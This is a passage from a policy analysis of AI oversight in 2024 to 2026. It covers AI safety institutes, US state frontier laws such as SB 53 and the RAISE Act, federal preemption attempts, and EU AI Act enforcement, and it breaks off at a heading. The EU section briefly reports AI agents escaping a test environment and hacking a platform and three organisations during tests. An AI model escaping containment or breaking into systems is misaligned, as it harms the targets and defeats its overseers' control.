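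The closest case to outright abolition was also in the United States. On Trump's first day back in office, the Department of Homeland Security ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. That would have included Biden's AI Safety and Security Board, though the board had no testing staff. Other small bodies may have closed elsewhere without much notice, as the British centre's board did.

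The bodies differed more in what happened to their work than in whether they survived. The British institute received more money and kept publishing, and the Korean one continued under a new law. The American one kept testing, but its budget did not grow, it lost two directors in 2026, and it stopped publishing.

Agreement between parties fits this pattern better than legal form does. Britain's institute did best despite having no statute, and the American one had almost the same legal basis. Labour had promised to strengthen the institute before it took office, and Lee's party had voted for the Korean law before he became president. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order, even though some Republicans in Congress supported the institute. All these commitments came before the change of power, so they were not simply inferred from the outcome.

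A body's budget predicts how much it can do, but predicts its survival less well, because the budget partly reflects the political support that survival also depends on. Early money may still have an effect of its own. The £100 million provided in 2023 paid for specialists before Labour took office, so the new ministers inherited a staff worth keeping. The American institute had about 30 people when its own government changed.

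A statute protecting an AI institute would matter most when political parties disagree about keeping it, but no country has yet had a government determined to close an institute with that protection. Britain must hold its next general election by August 2029. If the winner comes from outside the two parties that built the AI Security Institute, it could close the institute without a vote in Parliament, because no statute protects it.

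## US state laws and the attempts to preempt them, 2024 to 2026

A US president can change federal AI policy in a day but cannot repeal a state law. After Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, developers no longer had to report their safety tests to the federal government. On 1 January 2026, 346 days later, a California law began requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. These duties differ from those in Biden's order, but California did not need federal approval to impose them.

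State law can therefore keep some oversight in place when federal policy changes. But it gives a state only legal authority over developers, not the staff or methods to test their models. California's incident reports go to its Office of Emergency Services, which mostly deals with wildfires and earthquakes. Neither California nor New York has set up a testing laboratory like the AISI.

### Who can displace a state law

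Preemption means that federal law overrides state law. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, but federal law here means the Constitution itself, treaties, statutes, and rules that agencies adopt under statutory authority. Congress can specify in a statute which state laws it preempts. Courts can also find that preemption is implied, for example where a company could not obey both the state and the federal law.

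In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that made large online platforms remove or label deceptive AI-generated election content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the 1996 provision that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026) reports that another federal court held that the Clean Air Act preempted a New York law that would have charged energy producers $75 billion. Both rulings depended on statutes that Congress had passed decades earlier, and Congress has passed no comparable statute on the safety of AI models.

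A president cannot fill that gap alone. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a memorandum from George W. Bush could not make Texas courts follow a judgment of the International Court of Justice, because neither a treaty nor a statute gave him that power. An agency also can preempt state law only within the authority Congress has given it.

A court can also strike down a state law for violating the Constitution directly, even if no federal statute conflicts with it. Elon Musk's company xAI argues that Minnesota's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs violates the First Amendment's protection of speech. A judge refused to block the ban in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. That reason has little bearing on whether the law is valid, and xAI has appealed. The Justice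 Department supported the company, arguing that Minnesota prohibits conduct that federal law allows (The New Republic's *Trump’s DOJ and Elon Musk Think AI Has a Right to Turn*). States can normally prohibit such conduct unless Congress has forbidden them to.

### What the frontier laws require

California's first attempt at a frontier-model law failed without federal preemption. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024, after objections from AI companies and several California Democrats in Congress. He then asked a group of experts for advice, and signed a milder bill, SB 53, on 29 September 2025.

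SB 53 covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone could soon die or be seriously injured. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

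SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services to let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by complying with an equally strict federal rule. The office must withdraw that permission if the federal rule stops being equivalent, so California would not need to pass a new law if the federal government later weakened or repealed its rule.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature passed a stronger version in June 2025 that would have banned developers from releasing models posing an unreasonable risk of severe harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated lower fines and the removal of this ban before signing the act that December, days after Trump ordered federal action against state AI laws. The final version uses thresholds close to California's but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also creates an office in the state's financial regulator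 to oversee developers. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires an annual audit, which the California and New York laws do not. California addressed auditing in further laws in 2026. An audit duty matters for the buffer because it gives a state outside evidence about a company without the state having to hire its own testers.

The three frontier laws are similar enough that a House draft of June 2026 appeared to draw on all of them. Hendrix (2026) attributes this finding to the law firm DLA Piper in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. DLA Piper also warned, in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that the draft could preempt the three laws.

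### Eight attempts in nineteen months

Attempts to preempt state AI laws began in May 2025, when the House passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on most such laws.

| Date | Attempt | What it would do | Effect on state AI laws by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to July 2025 | Clause in the budget bill | Stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years | None; the Senate removed it |
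| November to December 2025 | Proposed clause in the annual defence bill | Bar states from regulating AI | None; Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Order 14365 | Have federal agencies sue states and withhold some broadband money | Binds agencies, not states |
| 20 March 2026 | White House framework | Ask Congress for a single national standard | None; a recommendation |
| 4 June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Freeze state laws on AI development for three years | None; a discussion draft |
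| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement | Declare that some state laws conflict with federal law | None; a proposal |
| 23 July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Bar state duties on developers in three areas | None; a bill |
| 19 November 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act | Displace only weaker state laws | None; an outline |

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Opposition to preemption was weaker than that count suggests, because Senator Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned the five-year version they had agreed on. Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025) describes how Trump and the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, were trying again by November, this time through the defence bill. Supporters of unrelated measures often try to attach them to that bill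 because Congress passes it every year.

After the second failure, Trump issued Executive Order 14365. It told the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving the money left over after paying for networks in a $42.5 billion federal broadband programme. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue and that the attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected separately. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), argued that the president had no authority to eliminate state laws. The order's approach supports his argument, since it relies on court challenges instead of declaring the laws void.

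The FTC's proposed statement relies on a theory of implied preemption, under which a law like Colorado's would be preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme" (quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The commission voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on it, two days after *Trump v. Slaughter* let presidents dismiss commissioners at will. Even a final statement would be guidance that courts need not follow, though it might influence a judge already inclined to find a conflict.

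The June draft was the first of these attempts to offer federal duties in exchange for state ones. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it. The draft would have frozen state laws on how developers build models, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. The largest developers would have needed outside audits every six months, and CAISI would have received $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The freeze and the audit requirement would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

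Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law requiring summaries of training data and parts of another on watermarks. It described the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized". Critics quoted in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) saw little difference between federalizing these laws and eliminating them. Two technology trade groups supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, objected to the freeze. Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into separate bills. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House science committee approved the bills assigned to it, but these did not include the frontier safety provisions, which became the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925).

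No attempt in the table has displaced a state AI law. SB 53 is in force, and developers must prepare for New York's law, which takes effect in January. Order 14365 remains in effect, but only as an instruction to federal agencies. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026)), and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by 3 January 2027.

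### How the FRONTIER Act would preempt

Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) forbids states to "adopt or enforce" requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reports. States could still apply general laws, regulate the people and companies that use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably survive because they fall outside the three areas.

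The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers existing laws, because a court could read it as covering only obligations that a state adds after the bill passes. However, the sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause is meant to reach.

Section 9 is narrower than the June freeze but has no expiry date. Its ban on state duties protects anyone who builds an AI model, however small, while the federal duties that would replace state law apply only to developers of models above 10²⁶ operations. The heavier federal duties apply only to those developers that spend at least $1 billion on AI over three years. If a model below the threshold turned out to be dangerous, neither the federal duties nor a state disclosure law aimed at its developer would apply.

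A later administration could widen that gap, because the bill lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official would have to follow public rulemaking procedures and keep the law covering developers that present catastrophic risk, so a court could stop an obvious abuse. The bill would also create a gap after enactment, because Section 9 sets no delay for the ban on state requirements, while large developers would have up to a year to publish their first federal safety plans.

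The bill does let states enforce the federal duties. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and sue developers for up to $1 million per violation per day, which would provide some protection if the federal government lost interest in enforcing them. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

### The same strict law under a ceiling and a floor

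As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling in its three areas, barring states from going beyond the federal standard. On 19 November, after Democrats had won control of the next Congress, Trahan published an outline that changed this to floor preemption, under which a federal minimum displaces weaker state laws and leaves stricter ones in force. According to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to the change and Trahan might proceed without him.

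Suppose a state requires the largest developers to undergo an outside audit every six months, and Congress then requires one a year. If the federal rule is a ceiling, the state can no longer enforce its law, and a developer needs one audit a year. If the federal rule is a floor, the state law stands and the developer needs two. A federal floor would still override the law of a neighbouring state that required an audit only every two years.

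The difference grows if a later president leaves the federal office that licenses auditors without enough staff to function. The six-monthly audits continue under the floor, but under the ceiling the state still cannot act, because an agency's neglect does not repeal the statute that preempts state law. If Congress instead repealed the entire federal act, the state could usually start enforcing its old law again, since preemption suspends a state law but does not repeal it. Ceiling preemption therefore weakens the buffer most when a government keeps the federal statute but weakens the agency that administers it.

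A federal floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another. For example, a state might require two audits a year but exempt companies that the federal law covers. Someone would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one requirement at a time, and Trahan had not released the full text, which might settle this.

Senator Blackburn's March 2026 draft takes a third approach. It would preempt state laws only where they conflict with it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. The effect on the six-monthly audit would depend on how a court interpreted "conflict". A company could obey both rules by having two audits, but a judge might decide that the extra one obstructed what Congress wanted.

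### The argument over one national standard

Technology companies argue that AI products cross state lines, so different state rules force a company either to maintain several versions or to follow the strictest rule everywhere. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. Its president, Matt Schruers, cites online safety as an area where rules conflict, because some states require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. He told a December 2026 panel that small businesses suffer most because they can least afford to comply with many sets of rules (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

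CCIA also estimated that preemption would benefit the federal government by about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this would come from extra tax revenue as businesses adopted AI faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The figure depends on the association's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, so it is better read as a statement of the industry's position than as evidence for it.

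A stronger version of the argument does not depend on such a forecast. Catastrophic risks from a frontier model cross state borders, and the federal government has classified information and testing staff that states lack. With a single federal regulator, a developer would also not have to explain the same incident to several offices with different deadlines. Obernolte and Trahan presented the FRONTIER Act partly as a way to avoid such a patchwork (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*).

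Yet the cost of the patchwork is probably lowest for frontier safety. The state frontier laws are similar and place their main duties on a few companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford compliance staff. Differing rules on hiring software or children's accounts are a much greater threat to small businesses. The FRONTIER Act would leave nearly all of those rules in place, so the cost argument supports broad preemption better than it supports Section 9.

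State legislators reply that they acted because Congress had not. In June, 203 lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that companies would "almost certainly weaponize" it in court against state laws. The worry is reasonable because the draft depended on separating a model's development from its use, and many safeguards involve both. For example, if a state requires a chatbot to respond safely to a suicidal teenager, the developer may have to retrain the model to comply.

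Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative from Utah who signed the letter, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He also said the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, although his own bill dealt with such risks. His position makes sense if state law is a stopgap until Congress acts. It gives less support to keeping state regulation of frontier models permanently, even under a strong federal law.

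Butler accepted at the same panel that a federal law could bring consistency, but he wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Companies might then face the single standard Schruers wants, though a stricter one than many of them would choose. The two men disagree more about how strict that standard should be than about whether to have one.

Both sides have reason to hurry. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation, said in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026) that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because state laws accumulate. If he is right, delay in Congress favours the states, unless they weaken their laws first under pressure from Washington.

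### Pressure without preemption

In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to pass a broad statute on AI in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing, but it later weakened the law. The original statute required developers and users of these systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. It also required users to assess a system's likely effects and offer people an appeal. It was the first major test of whether a state would stand by its AI law, though it dealt with everyday decisions rather than frontier models.

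Order 14365 criticised the Colorado law by name, and xAI and the Justice Department later challenged the law in court. On 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The federal government's own AI guidance changed in nearly the opposite way in 2025, keeping testing and dropping notice.

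Federal pressure was only part of the cause. Before Order 14365, Polis had already expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and the legislature had voted in August 2025 to postpone its start from February to June 2026. The lawsuits and the threat to broadband money made it more expensive to defend a law that the governor already wanted to change. With the replacement, the Justice Department got much of what it wanted without having to prove its legal theory.

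Utah is a clearer case of political pressure. Fiefia's HB 286 would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. It would also have required a child protection plan from companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and were likely to attract minors. The bill cleared a House committee unanimously. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate.

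The White House letter had no legal force, but it could still work because it was addressed to a politician of the president's own party who could stop the bill himself. Such pressure can act faster than formal preemption. The letter helped stop the bill within a single legislative session, while Congress spent nineteen months considering ways to displace state laws without passing any.

Elsewhere, pressure did not prevent new laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act after Order 14365, though she had already weakened it. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law in 2026 despite CCIA's request for a veto. Hochul and Lamont are Democrats with little reason to fear Trump's disapproval. These few cases suggest that federal pressure works best on states whose leaders belong to the president's party or already have doubts about the law. They cannot show how many legislators decided not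 to introduce a bill.

States can still reverse the losses they took under pressure. Colorado can strengthen its law again by ordinary legislation, and no federal statute bars Utah from passing HB 286. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5% of the vote, so opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin his standing with his party's voters. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027 from the state Senate, where it died.

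## The EU AI Act as an outside anchor, 2021 to 2026

A US president cannot veto, defund or preempt a European law, whereas a White House letter helped stop a state bill in Utah. The EU's AI Act, in force since 1 August 2024, covers any company that puts an AI system or a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever it is based (*Regulating AI Agents*, 2026). From August 2025, the leading American developers therefore had to assess the risks of their most capable models under European law, about six months after the US government stopped requiring reports on those models.

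### Why an American company would follow a European rule

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, called this kind of influence the "Brussels effect". The EU has about 450 million consumers, and few large companies will give them up to avoid a rule. A company that has paid to meet European requirements may find it cheaper to apply them everywhere than to maintain a second version of its product. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) separates this *de facto* effect from a *de jure* one, in which companies that already comply lobby their own governments for the same rules so that domestic competitors bear the same costs.

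A company that keeps selling in Europe will follow a European rule everywhere if the extra cost of doing so is lower than the cost of keeping a separate version for the rest of the world. Safety tests of general-purpose models fit this condition well, because a company trains a model once and can sell it on both continents, so extending a European test to America costs almost nothing. The condition is harder to meet for labels on AI-generated pictures, since software can switch them on or off by the user's location at very little cost. A company can also keep a product out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 when its licence for the Llama 3.2 vision models excluded European users.

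Documents are even easier to reuse than tests. A company can send the risk assessment it wrote for EU regulators to a regulator in California, and if it publishes the assessment, anyone can use it.

Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung applied Bradford's theory to AI in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), while the Act was still a draft. They tentatively concluded that both the *de facto* and *de jure* effects were likely for parts of it. They thought the *de facto* effect was particularly likely at large US technology companies with "high-risk" systems, the Act's term for AI in areas such as hiring, credit and law enforcement. Nobody can test that prediction yet, because the EU has postponed the duties on those systems. The evidence so far concerns general-purpose models, which legislators added after the Commission's 2021 proposal.

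*Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025) criticises Bradford for treating companies' compliance as an endorsement of European values. Companies' motives matter for an outside anchor because a company that complies only to avoid penalties will probably do less once the penalties look unlikely.

### The duties and the code of practice

Since 2 August 2025 every provider of a general-purpose model has had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, as The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) sets out. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in Biden's order. Providers of models with systemic risk must also test them (including by trying to make them misbehave), reduce the risks they find, protect the models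 from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them.

In July 2025, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice, written by 13 independent experts, that turns these duties into detailed steps. Companies that sign the code can show compliance by following it. Those that don't sign still have all the legal duties and must demonstrate compliance "through other means", according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

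Kroet (2025) reported that some 26 companies signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI at the start. By September 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI but none of the leading Chinese developers. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security (Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025)). Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and included measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). Meta did sign a separate European code on AI-generated content in July 2026, days before the Act's labelling duties took effect, according to the trade publication PPC Land.

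### What American developers changed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before the model duties applied, so the frameworks' existence is not evidence of a Brussels effect. Their wording is somewhat better evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's promise to update its framework at least yearly and to assess whether it is appropriate for managing "systemic risk". That is the Act's term, and the promised review is close to the one set out in the code.

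Anthropic also has a Frontier Compliance Framework, separate from its voluntary safety policy. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of how developers change such documents, reproduces the framework's changelog, which mentions four categories of systemic risk. But the study interprets another part of the framework as written for California's frontier law. The framework apparently serves both regulators, as the theory predicts, so it is impossible to tell how much of it would disappear if Europe repealed its law and California kept its own.

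The changelog also suggests that the law leaves Anthropic to decide much of what its compliance framework contains. In July 2026 the company revised the framework's threshold for automated AI research to match an update to its voluntary policy. Earlier versions of the framework were missing from the company's portal when the study collected its data, so outsiders could not easily check what had changed.

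Compliance was worse on training data. In March 2026, seven months after the duty to publish summaries of training content began to apply to new models, *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) searched for summaries from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI and found none. The search may have missed some, since the Act does not say exactly where companies must put them. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to comply. Still, Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv that they were working on understanding the requirements. At the time of the search, the Commission could not yet fine companies for ignoring the duty.

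The strongest evidence that companies changed their conduct comes from how they reported incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had informed them before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The companies might have told the Commission about events this large even without a legal duty, and California also requires incident reports. But a European regulator was now getting safety information that American developers no longer had to give the US federal government.

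Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in November that the companies had reported incidents, but that Brussels lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She added that developers did not always know what their agents were doing.

### Four months of enforcement

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, examine models and order companies to reduce risks. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission can also fine a provider €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the limit for any company with annual turnover above €500 million. Meta had revenue of $56.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and at that rate for a full year, its maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion.

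The Commission can also take a model off the market. When a journalist asked about the OpenAI incidents in September, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

So far the AI Office has only asked model developers questions. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, 22 days after gaining its powers. Providers of systemic-risk models got extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By October more than 30 companies had received requests, including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (dpa, *KI-Angriffe*, 2026). *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the office had found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered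 insufficient, but Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) noted that her publication had not verified this. On 6 November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which ones affected Europe and how they had changed their safety practices.

In mid-October, *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* (Hardwareluxx) reported that the Commission had not established a breach or imposed a sanction. In late November, campaigners were still urging EU leaders to move from information requests to evaluations, fines and market removal (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Four months without a fine does not suggest weakness by the Commission's usual standards, since its first fine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, came two years after it opened the case. But Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which campaigned for early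 use of the powers, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*).

The most serious legal dispute is whether the Act covers the incidents. It generally exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the models that broke out were under test. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, one of the Act's lead negotiators, say this leaves Europeans "unprotected". Regnier replied that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). No court has ruled on the question. If the Commission is wrong, the EU has the least power over developers in the months before a release, when a company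 may be running its most capable model only internally.

### Building the Act and postponing it

The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI before most of the Act's high-risk duties had begun. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, according to the compliance site Agent Liability EU, and it entered into force on 27 July 2026.

| Step | Dates | Days |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 21 April 2021 to 1 August 2024 | 1,198 |
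| Omnibus, from proposal to entry into force | 19 November 2025 to 27 July 2026 | 250 |
| Model duties, from start to Commission enforcement | 2 August 2025 to 2 August 2026 | 365 |
| Stand-alone high-risk duties, original start to new start | 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 | 487 |

The omnibus also moved the duties for AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts from August 2027 to August 2028.

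The EU postponed its duties almost five times as fast as it had enacted them, but this comparison overstates the asymmetry, because the Act built a whole regulatory system and the omnibus mainly changed dates and a limited set of provisions. The postponement also took 250 days, much longer than Trump's single day. The Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, both had to agree, and the new law took effect only six days before the stand-alone duties were due to start. If the negotiations had run a week longer, the duties would have applied. Because the older law was the default, legislative delay favoured oversight.

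The omnibus gives two reasons for the delay in its recitals, the explanatory text at the front of an EU law. The technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance were late, and so were the national authorities that would do much of the checking. Both are problems of capacity, since the EU had a durable statute years before it had the people and methods to apply it. Forcing companies to comply without the standards or the authorities might have produced a lot of paperwork and little oversight.

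More than 45 companies, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, also sought a delay, asking in July 2025 for two more years. "There is no grace period. There is no pause", Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier replied, as quoted in The Decoder's *No grace period, no pause* (2025). The Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties 138 days later.

More than 100 civil society groups, including European Digital Rights, opposed the wider package that contained the omnibus and would also have loosened privacy law. They argued that the Commission was presenting deregulation as technical simplification. They could also argue, from the late standards, that a government slow to prepare for a duty can cite its own delay as a reason to postpone the duty again.

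The transitional rules support the critics' case more than the dates do. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin falls under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, though separate rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. A company that starts selling a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore avoid the duties for as long as it leaves the tool largely unchanged. The delay gives companies 16 more months to release products on these terms. Many AI products change too often to stay exempt for long, but the postponement will permanently exempt the rest.

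The omnibus delayed the high-risk duties, with some lasting loss, but it did not dismantle the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it left the main duties on general-purpose models in place and expanded the AI Office's enforcement role. The omnibus also banned AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

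Legislators were also stricter than the Commission about the new start dates. The Commission had wanted to tie them to the availability of standards, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as deadlines. The final law fixes those dates whether or not the standards are ready. A second postponement before December 2027 would be much stronger evidence of dismantling than the first, because the Commission could no longer call the problem temporary.

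### Pressure from Washington

The Trump administration has mostly attacked EU digital laws other than the AI Act. In December 2025, after the EU fined Musk's platform X, the State Department imposed a visa ban on Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the law X had broken. In July 2026, when the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for large platforms, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price".

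The documented concessions are modest. In a joint trade statement of August 2025, the EU confirmed that it would not adopt network usage fees, which would have made large online services pay telecoms companies. In February 2025, the Commission withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm from AI, in the same week that Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the Paris AI summit. The Commission said it withdrew the proposal because it saw no prospect of legislators agreeing on the text. Given the timing, US pressure may have contributed, but negotiations had been stuck for some time.

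The omnibus is just as hard to attribute to Washington. It gave American companies some of what they wanted, but European manufacturers and Mistral had asked for more, and their lobbying could explain it without any American threat. The Commission also fined Google in the week before its AI powers began, which shows that it was still willing to penalise a US company.

American pressure may have had more effect on cases the Commission never opened, which nobody outside the Commission can count. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, the EU renewed its push for a global AI agreement in November because it hoped Trump would be weaker after losing both chambers of Congress. European officials evidently saw him as an obstacle, at least to new international rules.

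### People and access

The Act can make a developer keep a risk assessment, pay for tests and report an incident, but it has no power over the US government's own oversight work. If Congress stopped funding CAISI, the centre's testers would lose their jobs, while the companies' European duties would continue unchanged.

The EU has begun hiring its own testers. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported 38 additional staff to monitor companies, who may be largely the same team. A team of that size is slightly larger than the whole AISI was when Biden left office. The AI Office as a whole has about 125 employees, which Benifei considers far too few. In an open letter, The Future Society and other groups complained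 that the Act's most demanding duties rely on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

The US government can also interfere with access. The EU waited months to test Anthropic's Mythos model because of US export-control orders, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The White House reportedly asked developers to withhold models from Britain's institute as well. British testers had no legal right to the models, but the Commission does and still had to wait. If a European demand conflicts with an American prohibition, an American developer will probably obey the US government, because it can prosecute the company's executives.

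European law is therefore a better safeguard against an American government that has lost interest in oversight than against one that obstructs it. When interest returns, the companies will still have their incident procedures and risk assessments, and a new administration could ask for copies. That would save some of the work Commerce did in 2024 to find out what to ask developers, but almost none of the fifteen months the AISI spent hiring 30 people.

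## The federal return to model testing in 2026

In 2026 the US government regained interest in testing AI models under President Trump, who had revoked Biden's order. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but did not release to the general public. Anthropic tightly limited access to the model because of cybersecurity fears, according to Gulf News' *AI firm pulls Fable, Mythos models after Trump export control directive*. A private company was deciding who could use a tool that might help people hack banks or hospitals, and since January 2025 no federal rule had required it to tell the government about such a model in advance.

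CAISI responded first, announcing agreements on 5 May to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It was already cooperating with Anthropic and OpenAI. AI Law Wiki's *News-CAISI-Google-Microsoft-xAI-May-2026* (2026) adds that the White House was then considering an executive order on AI. Some officials compared the scheme they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines.

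By late May the White House had drafted an executive order and invited AI executives to the Oval Office to watch Trump sign it. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House called off the ceremony after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. Sacks reportedly called the draft "just something doomers wanted". Trump said he did not want a "blocker" to get in the way of the American lead over China.

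Trump signed a nearly identical order on 2 June, 498 days after the revocation. The main change gave the government up to 30 days with a model instead of 90. Both versions ruled out compulsory licensing. Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying their releases, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*. He also said the order was meant only for models that are a clear step up in hacking ability, such as Mythos.

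### How Order 14409 works

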